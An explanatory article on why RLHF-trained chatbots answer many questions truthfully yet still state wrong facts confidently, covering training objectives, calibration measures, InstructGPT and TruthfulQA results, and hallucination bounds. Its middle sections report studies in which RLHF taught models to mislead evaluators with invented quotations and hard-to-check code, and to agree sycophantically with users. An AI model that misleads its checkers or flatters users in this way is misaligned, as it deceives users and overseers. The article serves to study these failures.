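# Why RLHF-trained language models are truthful on many questions yet still make confident factual and reasoning errors

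## What RLHF trains, and what "truthful", "wrong" and "confident" mean

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini train these models on huge amounts of text, then adjust them, partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes them more likely to give answers that people prefer. These chatbots answer most common questions correctly, but they also give wrong dates, cite works that do not exist and draw conclusions that do not follow, usually in the same tone as their correct answers.

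In 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, calls the results mixed, with reliable answers to many questions but recurring weaknesses, such as outdated figures presented as current. One question asked how many migrants had reached the UK by small boat in the first half of 2026. Most of the chatbots gave correct figures, but on 4 August Google's Gemini answered 12,210. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study, relays the fact-checkers' explanation that this is the total reported up to 1 August (14,526) minus the arrivals in July (2,316). The subtraction is correct, but the total included 1 August, so 12,210 covers January to June plus one day of August.

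Other errors contain nothing true. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three answered wrongly. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which does not fit the four letters, and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. Researchers use "hallucination" to mean a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. Each chatbot could instead have abstained, which means declining to commit to an answer, for example by saying "I don't know".

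### What each stage of training rewards

Training begins with pretraining. At every position in a text, the model gives a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each token, which is a word or a piece of one), and the training procedure adjusts the model to raise the probability of the word that came next. It does this by minimising the loss, which is −log p(next word) averaged over the text. The loss is 0.69 for a word the model gave probability 0.5, and 4.6 for a word it gave probability 0.01. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that none of the statements in this text are labelled true or false.

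The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes a Wikipedia page on the Bob Marley Museum in Kingston that dated its founding to both 1986 and 1987. If a developer trained a model on that page, raising the probability of "1986" in one sentence would lower the loss, and so would raising the probability of "1987" in the other. Pretraining produces a base model, which imitates text well but has no particular habit of answering questions.

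Everything after pretraining is post-training. It commonly starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write example answers to prompts and the model trains on them with the same next-word loss. The loss now measures how closely the model matches the example answers, so reproducing a date from an example lowers the loss even if the writer got the date wrong.

Next, human raters read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to these choices. It gives each answer a score r, and developers usually assume that raters will prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so a two-point lead means an 88% chance of being preferred. The score therefore estimates rater approval, and a wrong date doesn't lower it if the raters never look up the date.

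In RLHF proper, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. In its common form the algorithm maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the model in training and π₀ the model as it stood after SFT. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from π₀, and β sets its weight. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. It trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one, with π₀ as the baseline. The information is the same in both methods: which of two answers somebody liked better.

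For mathematics, programming and other work that a machine can check, developers often add outcome-based reinforcement learning. A program compares the final answer with a key, or runs the code against tests, and gives a reward such as 1 or 0. This reward tracks truth more closely than the other training signals do, but it judges only the final result and works only where a key or tests exist. A derivation can earn the full reward when two mistakes cancel out, while a slip in the final step of an otherwise sound derivation leaves it with no reward. Answer keys can also be wrong. According to The Star, Google has complained that SimpleQA, OpenAI's widely used test of 4,326 short factual questions, contains incorrect information.

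Each stage trains on signals that correlate with truth, not on truth itself. Most of what people write about capital cities is right, raters mark down the mistakes they notice, and most answer keys are correct. This correlation is presumably why RLHF improved truthfulness in OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early RLHF-trained model from 2022. The correlation should be weaker for details that few texts mention and few raters would look up.

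### Four failures that look alike

The simplest failure is a false statement of fact. Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary above the search results, gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986. Some false statements used to be true. In Full Fact's test, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. An up-to-date source would correct that answer but would do little to fix an invented acronym.

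Gemini's 12,210 came from a faulty inference. The total and the July figure were each correct, but Gemini treated a total to 1 August as a total to 31 July. Giving a model better facts does not by itself correct how it draws conclusions from them.

A third problem is that an answer, even a true one, may not match its sources. Oumi, an AI start-up, ran the SimpleQA questions through AI Overviews for the New York Times in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had moved the product from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers whose linked pages did not fully support them also rose, from 37% to 56%. Together, these figures imply that the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%. Oumi checked the answers with its own AI systems, which also make mistakes, so the exact values deserve some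 caution. An answer can also be wrong when its linked source is right. In response to a question about when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the Overview linked to the organisation's own list, which includes him, but stated that there was no record of his induction.

Finally, a model may state something that it internally represents as false, which in ordinary speech would be lying rather than being mistaken. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) defines honesty as agreement between a model's statements and its beliefs, and accuracy as agreement between its beliefs and the facts. It tests whether models stay consistent with their beliefs under pressure or incentives to lie. By these definitions, a model that represents the museum's opening year as 1987 and says 1987 is honest but wrong, while one that represents it as 1986 and says 1987 to please the user is dishonest.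 Both give the same answer, so a wrong answer alone is not evidence of deceit. *The MASK Benchmark* also notes that developers often treat truthfulness tests as tests of honesty, although those tests mostly measure accuracy.

### Truthful is not the same as accurate

In test scores, "accuracy" more often means the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. "Truthfulness" here means making few false statements. The two can differ when a model may decline to answer, because declining is neither a correct answer nor a false statement.

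Suppose two models are asked the same ten questions. The first answers all ten and gets six right, so its accuracy is 60% and it has made four false statements. The second answers three, all correctly, and says "I don't know" to the other seven, so its accuracy is only 30% but it has said nothing false. Which model is better depends on the use, since the first is better for a pub quiz but the second is almost certainly better for drug doses.

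Real models differ in this way too. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, its o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older model scores slightly higher on accuracy, because accuracy scoring rewards guessing. But on the questions each model tried to answer, the newer one was right about 46% of the time and the older one about 24%.

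Horokh and Rizzo (2026) observe in their MIT lecture notes, *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, that a model which always outputs "I don't know" has a hallucination rate of exactly zero. Such a model is useless, so a low rate of false statements means little unless we also know how often the model answered.

### Three things that "confident" can mean

To most users, a confident answer is one worded assertively, without "probably" or "I think". According to TRT Haber, the main complaint of Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, was that chatbots use the same assured tone whether their answers are correct, out of date or about something that has not happened yet. Polished answers can also mislead. *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, in The Straits Times, covers a study in which the start-up Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news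 to four chatbots. The study found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were also the most likely to contain buried factual errors. Forum AI graded the answers with its own model.

To measure confidence from wording, researchers have to convert the wording into numbers. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the usual methods: people assign values to set phrases, a small calibration set supplies the mapping, or a second language model reads the answer in context and infers a score. For example, "I am not very sure" might become 0.3. A hedge can also qualify the wrong part of an answer. ChatGPT's reply about PGGB began by noting that the letters can have different meanings depending on context, but it did not warn that the meaning it then made up might be wrong.

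The second meaning is a stated percentage, as when a user asks for an answer and a confidence and the model writes "90%". The number is generated text like the rest of the answer, so it may not reflect any quantity inside the model, even though it looks more exact than a hedge.

The third meaning of "confident" is that the model gives its own words a high probability. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) defines this confidence for an answer of n tokens as p^(1/n), where p is the product of the token probabilities. If three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the confidence is its cube root, about 0.71. The root keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long.

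A low token probability, though, may reflect the many ways to word an answer rather than doubt about the answer itself. The model has to divide its probability among "1986", "in May 1986" and "the year was 1986", even though they all give the same year. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) describes a way to measure the model's confidence in the claim itself, however it is phrased. The researcher appends the model's answer to the question (for example, 897 for 952 − 55), adds the prompt "True/false:", and reads off the probability of the word "True".

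The three measures can disagree, and which is most reliable is an open question. Tao and colleagues compared them across 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, and found that hedging language, as scored by a second model, tracked correctness better than either stated numbers or token probabilities. This result is surprising and probably fragile. The models answered from a template designed to draw out both numbers and verbal cues, which is not how people chat. With small models, the judging model also tended to assign high uncertainty to replies that had ignored the instructions, many of which were wrong anyway. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) is less encouraging about verbal cues, reporting that language models largely reproduce the order in which people rank probability terms, but not the calibration of human judgement.

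### Calibration and how to compute it

Calibration is agreement between confidence and results. Kalai and colleagues use the standard example of a weather forecaster. If the forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days with a forecast 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other value. For a calibrated model, about 80% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 should be correct.

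The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (group size / total) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It has a confidence of 0.9 in 60 of them and gets 45 of those right, so its accuracy is 0.75 and the gap is 0.15. It has a confidence of 0.6 in the other 40 and gets 26 right, so its accuracy is 0.65 and the gap is 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The model is overconfident in the larger group and slightly underconfident in the smaller one, but these gaps don't cancel because the ECE uses their absolute values.

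A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help identify which answers to distrust. The model in the example got 71 of 100 answers right. If it had given every answer a confidence of 0.71, its ECE would have been zero, but its right and wrong answers would have had the same confidence. For this reason Tao and colleagues also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5, and the model in the example scores about 0.56, which is poor.

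An ECE also measures only one kind of confidence at a time. The 0.11 above might be based on the model's token probabilities, which ordinary users never see. If the chatbot states all 100 answers without hedging, and the user takes each one as certain, then the confidence conveyed to the user is 1.0 for every answer. Accuracy is still 0.71, so the gap is 0.29.

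## InstructGPT: what human approval improved, and where approval and truth came apart

OpenAI's InstructGPT is an early and unusually well-documented case of RLHF making a model more truthful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built it from GPT-3, a base model whose largest version has 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for SFT and ranked sets of four to nine model outputs for some 33,000 prompts. OpenAI then trained a reward model to predict the rankings. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time.

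OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labeled training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". The evaluation guidelines give the example of a user who asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. Answering "It's not totally clear" is misleading because it accepts the false premise, which a truthful answer would refute. Under these guidelines, a much more helpful answer could still beat a slightly more truthful one, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medicine or law.

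So the reward model was trained on the judgments of people who put truth second. They were also poorly equipped to judge specialised claims, since OpenAI generally told them to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, and most comparisons had only one rater.

Truthfulness still improved. On closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a supplied text, an answer should contain only information from the input. GPT-3 made something up in 41% of these answers and InstructGPT in 21%. These tasks probably suit human feedback, because a rater can check the answer against the source text.

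### A test made of popular misconceptions

The other main evidence comes from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test of 817 questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. A model trained on human writing may repeat the false belief because people often write it down. Lin and colleagues built the test to catch these errors, which they call imitative falsehoods, meaning false answers that have a high probability given the training text.

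Other errors don't come from human misconceptions. When asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 answered 14812 instead of 152,643, and a model that learned its training data better should get closer. But better learning can make imitative falsehoods worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only "You smash a mirror", which is useless but not false, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

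Lin and colleagues tried their first batch of questions on the largest GPT-3 and removed those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 similar questions without trying them on the model. The test is therefore much harder for GPT-3 than a random sample of everyday questions, and a low score doesn't mean the model gets most things wrong. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, against 94% for a human participant with internet access.

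Selecting questions this way could also have favoured odd phrasings that happened to produce wrong answers. To check, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form. Larger models did better on those versions, as they do on most tests. Paraphrasing the original questions hardly changed the scores. Both results suggest that misconceptions, rather than odd phrasing, caused most of the wrong answers.

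The scoring counts "I have no comment" as truthful, so the test also records whether an answer is informative. The distinction matters a lot for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues report these scores for the 175-billion-parameter models with the standard question-and-answer prompt:

| Model | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (base model) | 28.4% | 25.1% |
| After SFT | 51.5% | 27.1% |
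| After RLHF | 75.5% | 75.2% |
| After RLHF with pretraining text mixed in (InstructGPT) | 71.2% | 68.9% |

SFT raised the share of true answers by 23 points but the share of answers that were both true and informative by only two, so most of its gain came from answers that avoided falsehood by saying little. The large gain in true and informative answers appeared only after RLHF.

The exact sizes of these differences are less certain than they look in the table. The scores came from models trained to imitate human verdicts. Ouyang and colleagues call the improvement in the human evaluations "small but significant", although their introduction says that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. The scores also depended on the prompt. When it included an instruction to say "I have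 no comment" unless completely certain, the largest InstructGPT's share of true answers fell from 71.2% to 61.0%, the opposite of what one would expect.

### Why preference training works on misconceptions

GPT-3's training text contained the superstition about mirrors and almost certainly also contained explanations that it is false, so the base model can produce either. Raters mostly know which answer is right or can quickly find out, so the reward model learns to score the correction higher. Because the model can already give both answers, RLHF only has to make the correction more likely.

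The RLHF objective (reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model π₀) has a known optimum:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward. Suppose the SFT model gives the myth a probability of 0.6 and the correction 0.3, the correction's reward is 2 points higher, and β is 1. The odds of correction to myth start at 1 to 2. Training multiplies them by e², about 7.4, which makes them 3.7 to 1. Real training stops short of the optimum, but it shifts the odds in the same direction.

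The same formula explains why RLHF does much less to improve answers about an obscure person's birthday. If a model spreads its probability over hundreds of dates and the raters don't know the right one either, no date gets a higher reward and the odds stay the same.

The evidence that the model "already knew" the correct answers is mixed. Lin and colleagues found that prompts asking GPT-3 to be careful made it more truthful but did not raise the share of answers that were both true and informative, so an instruction alone was not enough to produce the corrections. But the InstructGPT prompts were mostly requests for writing and brainstorming, with open questions making up about 12%, and they seem unlikely to have taught the model the facts behind hundreds of misconceptions. Later models also fit the view that the knowledge was already there. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*,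 a 2025 post, the test's creators report that base models score substantially below chat models that do equally well on general capability tests. They take this as a sign that post-training gives models a more "truthful orientation", as distinct from more knowledge.

### How to pass TruthfulQA without reading the questions

TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice form, which became popular because it is easy to score. One item asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is about, and two of its options are smoking weed and smoking marijuana. Since these mean the same thing and only one option can be right, a test-taker can rule out both without knowing the song. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, reported that a simple decision tree built on tricks like this could theoretically reach 79.6% accuracy with the questions hidden. The version he ran got about two-thirds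 of the items right.

Models may not actually use this shortcut. The test's creators responded with a version that offers only one true and one false answer, and compared models on both versions. If models had been using the extra options to rule out answers, strong models should have done better with more options, but nearly all did better with two. The creators concluded that past results were probably valid, but still recommended the new version because future models might learn the shortcut. In the comments on *Gaming TruthfulQA*, one of them also accepted that the test contains some labelling mistakes, but disputed that there were many.

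The two-option version can also be partly solved without reading the questions. *Judging by the Cover*, a study from September 2026, fitted a simple statistical classifier to six surface features of each answer, including its length, how much it hedges and whether it opens with a negation. The classifier told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time. Negation was the strongest cue: 25% of the true answers open with one, against 6% of the false ones, as one might expect in a test about myths, where the right answer is often "No". The study also provides a cleaned set of 476 of the 790 pairs, on which the classifier gets 52.2%. Language models rank in much the same order on the cleaned set as on the full one, which suggests that these cues have not badly distorted comparisons.

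None of this directly affects the InstructGPT result, because InstructGPT wrote out its answers. It matters more that a good score, as Lin and colleagues warned, would not show that a model is truthful in a specialised field, in long texts or in an extended chat. By early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model the test's creators tried, was probably close to human performance on the two-option version. A model can therefore largely avoid repeating popular myths and still invent references.

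### Mistakes that InstructGPT still made

Ouyang and colleagues listed several simple mistakes that InstructGPT made, including accepting false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it wrote that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state, mentioned other theories, and added that no hard scientific evidence supports any of them. This hedge is misplaced because it questions the explanations but not the premise that eating socks is important. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too few questions with false premises for the model to learn to reject them.

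InstructGPT also hedged unnecessarily. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, and discussed the density of the cannonball. This may have been because OpenAI told raters to reward "epistemic humility". They may therefore have favoured hedged answers, and the reward model would have learned this preference. If so, RLHF has no fixed tendency to make models sound confident, because their tone depends on what the raters reward.

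Any attentive reader can see what is wrong with the sock answer. More data and better instructions can fix errors like this, at least in principle, because raters will notice them and mark them down. This reasoning doesn't apply to errors that raters miss.

### Training on the verdicts of people who miss errors

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, deliberately set up that situation. They chose two tasks that are hard to check quickly but have reliable answer keys. In QuALITY, a reading task, the model reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picks one of two possible answers to a question, and argues for it. In APPS, a programming task, it writes a Python program, which counts as correct if it passes all the official tests (34 on average).

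Wen and colleagues started from two open models with about 7 billion parameters each, gave them SFT, and then ran RLHF with three rewards. Two were reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's verdicts, given without a time limit, on arguments about such questions. The other was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they used a simple rule to imitate one. Their evaluators in a pilot had checked each program with 2.4 simple tests on average, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest official tests and 0 otherwise.

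Then people judged the outputs from before and after RLHF. The reading task used 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had the passage and three minutes per question. The programming task used ten students experienced in Python, who had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. The judges earned more money for correct verdicts and did not know which model had written each output.

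Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups, but the verdicts did:

| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs accepted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

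In the first row the evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

After RLHF, the models' wrong outputs were harder to detect. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the earlier version's evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and its arguments often contradicted themselves. For a question on open-access journals, the RLHF-trained model supported the wrong answer with made-up quotations full of figures, such as $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. The evaluator agreed, citing the figures. The programming model learned to write tangled code with fewer helper functions. People found this code hard to read, so they had to judge it by testing. One such program passed every test that the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, yet the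 evaluators easily recognized that it was wrong.

The evaluators were apparently no less careful with the later outputs. On programming, they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. A few gullible people do not explain the result either, since between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more errors after RLHF. The most useful check kept the same training procedure but replaced the human-like reward with true correctness. Correctness then went up, and wrong outputs misled people far less often, which points to the reward as the cause.

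The paper's title does not mean that the models intended to deceive anyone. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. This type of probe had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a deliberately sabotaged model, but it did little better than chance on their own model. This is consistent with a model that does not represent its wrong answers as wrong, though one failed probe is weak evidence.

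The experiment used models that were small even by 2024 standards, and its tasks were narrow. The programming reward simulated hasty checking, so that row shows what happens when raters check hastily, but doesn't show that commercial developers rely on such raters. The Chatbot Arena row is harder to dismiss because the reward came from ordinary users' votes.

### How a wrong answer can earn more than a right one

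A simple scoring example shows how human approval can diverge from truth. Suppose raters give 1 point to an answer they believe is right and 0 to one they can see is wrong, and add 0.4 for confident wording. They recognise every right answer but miss some errors.

A hedged right answer then scores 1.0. An assured wrong answer scores 0.4 for its assurance, plus the share of errors that raters miss. In the Chatbot Arena set-up, evaluators missed about 47% of errors before RLHF, so the wrong answer would score 0.87, less than the hedged right one. After RLHF they missed 70%, so it would score 1.10, more than the right one. In general, the wrong answer scores higher whenever the bonus for assurance is larger than the share of errors that raters catch. The bonus of 0.4 is invented, and Wen and colleagues measured verdicts on correctness, not on tone, but this condition holds for any numbers.

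An assured right answer scores 1.4, more than any other response, so a model still scores best by telling the truth when it can find it. But suppose its best guess has only a 20% chance of being right, and raters give "I don't know" 0.3 points. If raters miss 70% of errors, an assured guess scores 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 1.1 = 1.16 on average, almost four times as much as abstaining. The same reward can therefore train a model to answer truthfully about mirrors while guessing confidently about obscure dates.

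The bonus has some experimental support. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) describes an experiment in which people annotated model outputs whose assertiveness and complexity had been deliberately varied. People preferred the more assertive outputs. Assertiveness also distorted their judgement of what errors an output contained, so it affects both terms in the calculation. Overall preference scores under-represented factuality and inconsistency. The evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive was only preliminary.

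*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found a similar bias one step later, in the reward models used for RLHF, which tended to give higher scores to answers that state high confidence, whatever their quality. A model trained against such a reward scores higher by writing "90%" more often, and the study found that RLHF led models to overstate their confidence in words, which is separate from its effect on token probabilities. The study tested two remedies. One includes explicit confidence scores in the reward model's training so that it can learn to link stated confidence to quality. The other adjusts each reward based on its difference from a running average of past rewards. Both reduced calibration error and kept performance about level with standard RLHF, so this kind of overconfidence doesn't seem to be an unavoidable result of preference training.

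### Agreeing with the user

Raters may also reward an answer for agreeing with them. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with users sycophancy, and it leads to factual errors whenever the user is wrong. For example, a rater who believes that the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987 will think an answer with the correct year is wrong.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) looked for this in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public preference data. The researchers described each pair of answers by 23 features and used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. All else being equal, people favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs. The statistical model predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data (roughly 72%). The features, including agreement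 with the user, therefore seem to capture most of what a large preference model could learn from these choices.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows this claim. It re-examined three sets of preference data, including Chatbot Arena's, with a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred answers were on average somewhat more validating than rejected ones, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing was appropriate, and a preference for agreement does not harm truthfulness when the user is right. The study concludes that preference data can favor agreement in some cases, depending on the subject, the user's openness and the collection method, but it does not find that human feedback teaches flattery in general.

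### Can better graders close the gap?

Developers now often let AI systems do some of the grading, which removes human impatience but may not stop surface cues from influencing the grades. *Judging by the Cover* examined this problem in truth classifiers, not in the reward models of commercial chatbots. The researchers trained small language models to tell TruthfulQA's true answers from its false ones, then tested them on 131 new questions about misconceptions with the style reversed, so that the false answer was longer, hedged and opened with "No", while the true one was a bare assertion. A classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B was right only 26.7% of the time, far worse than guessing, so it had evidently learned to go by style. Training it on the cleaned set raised this to 45.0%, still no better than chance. The classifier favoured hedging, whereas human raters favoured assertiveness, so the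 style a grader rewards depends on the examples it learned from.

A natural reply is that human feedback itself is not the problem, and that developers should give raters more time, better tools or more expertise. This works in the calculation above. If experts miss only 5% of errors and give no bonus for tone, the 20% guess earns 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24, less than the 0.3 for "I don't know", so the model does better to abstain. Wen and colleagues' run with true correctness as the reward also supports the reply, at least for tasks with a reliable answer key.

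Partial improvements look less promising. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the first reward for the reading task came from people who had no time limit, yet acceptance of wrong answers still rose by 24 points. The programmers could run the code and accepted fewer wrong outputs than the readers did, but their rate also rose, by 18 points. The comparison is rough because the tasks and people differed, and the study did not vary the evaluators' skill.

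They do discuss several ways of using language models to help raters, such as splitting a task into smaller parts, generating test cases, writing critiques, or having two models debate the answer in front of a judge. They point out that most studies of these methods had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. Verdicts from several experts working without a time limit come closest to true correctness, but they consider these too expensive to collect at the scale training needs.

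## Birthdays: why facts seen once go wrong

Even if raters caught every error, RLHF would start from a base model that has learned to complete "was born on" with a date, whether or not it has any information about the right one. This tendency can survive post-training. OpenAI's paper "Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

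Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining would lead to errors like this even if every statement in the training text were true. Their proof can't cover every language model, because some never make false statements, such as one that always outputs "I don't know" or one that only repeats sentences from error-free training data. The proof therefore has to use a property that pretraining gives a model and that these two lack.

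### Using a language model as a classifier

The proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. It starts with a finite set of plausible statements, some valid (the set V) and the rest errors (the set E). The recognition test is to label each item in a mix of these statements as valid or not. Half the items come from the same source as the training text, and so are valid, and the other half are errors picked at random.

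A language model can take this test without further training, because it gives every statement a probability. We label a statement valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements, and invalid otherwise.

Suppose the statements give the birthdays of 1,000 people, all mentioned equally often. Ignoring leap years, there are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones, so the threshold is 1/364,000. The model has learned 500 of the birthdays and gives each of those true statements a probability of 1/1,000. For each of the other 500 people, it divides 1/1,000 evenly among 365 dates, so each date gets 1/365,000, just below the threshold.

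As a classifier, this model accepts the 500 true statements it has learned and rejects everything else. It labels all the false statements correctly and half the true ones wrongly, so it misclassifies 25% of the test. When it writes statements, half are about people whose birthdays it hasn't learned, and nearly all of those give a wrong date. About 50% of its statements are therefore false, which is twice its misclassification rate.

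Theorem 1 generalises this. For any language model and any error-free source of training text,

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the probability that a statement the model writes is false, and err_iiv is its misclassification rate on the test ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, or 1/364 in the example. The term δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all statements above the threshold and their total probability in the source of the training text. In the example both totals are 0.5, so δ is zero and the bound is 0.497. The actual error rate is 0.499.

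The proof treats statements above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the classifier errs by accepting false statements. Each of these makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with probability greater than 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's misclassification rate.

Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the true statements it rejects. True statements make up half the test, so the total probability of the rejected ones in the source text is twice their share of the test. The total probability the model assigns below the threshold must be within δ of that figure. Little of it can go to true statements, because there are at most |V| of them there and each gets at most 1/|E|, for a total of at most |V|/|E|. The rest goes to false statements.

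### Why pretraining produces calibrated models

The bound does not rule out models that never make false statements, because their δ is large. Horokh and Rizzo note that δ is close to 1 for the model that always outputs "I don't know", which makes the bound useless. The model in the birthday example could also avoid errors by mentioning only the 500 people it knows. It would then give a total probability of 1 to statements that make up only half of the source text, so δ would be 0.5, which cancels the bound. Such a model predicts text very badly. Its loss is infinite because it gives half of the true birthdays a probability of zero.

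Pretraining generally pushes δ towards zero. Suppose we multiply the probability of every statement above the threshold by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s is δ, apart from its sign. If δ isn't zero, a small change in s would lower the loss, so training should leave a model flexible enough to make this adjustment with a small δ.

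A small δ is a weak form of calibration, because δ is measured at only one threshold. A model that gave every statement the same probability would have a δ of zero, even though it had learned nothing.

### Birthdays and country capitals

How often a model errs also depends on how hard its statements are to classify. A model can learn spelling and grammar from recurring patterns and apply them to sentences it has never seen. Birthdays have no such pattern, so a model can't infer one person's birthday from a million others. Horokh and Rizzo describe this difference using the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that a family of rules can label in every possible way. The VC dimension is comparatively low for grammar, which has a compact description, but for birthdays it grows with the number of people.

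Theorem 3 covers facts of this kind, which Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary. Each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a set of possible answers and independently of all other questions. The training data consist of N examples, each of which pairs a question with either its correct answer or an abstention. A question is a singleton if exactly one example answers it, and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%,

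err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to a question (the smallest such number, if questions differ).

For birthdays, |E_c| is 364. If the singleton rate is 0.20 and there are 100 million training examples, the bound is

0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − δ ≈ 0.18 − δ.

A calibrated base model would thus give a false birthday at least 18% of the time, if people came up in questions as often as they do in the training data. The minimum error rate can't be much higher than this, because Kalai and colleagues describe a procedure that produces a calibrated model with an error rate of at most sr − sr/365 + 13/√N, or about 20.1% here.

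Alan Turing devised the estimate behind the singleton rate, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose we remove one of the 100 million examples at random. There is a 20% chance that it was a singleton, in which case none of the remaining examples answers its question. A newly collected example is in almost the same position as the one we removed, so about 20% of new examples should also concern a birthday missing from the data. Statisticians call this share the missing mass. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) first used it to derive a bound on hallucination, for a simpler setting without questions or abstentions.

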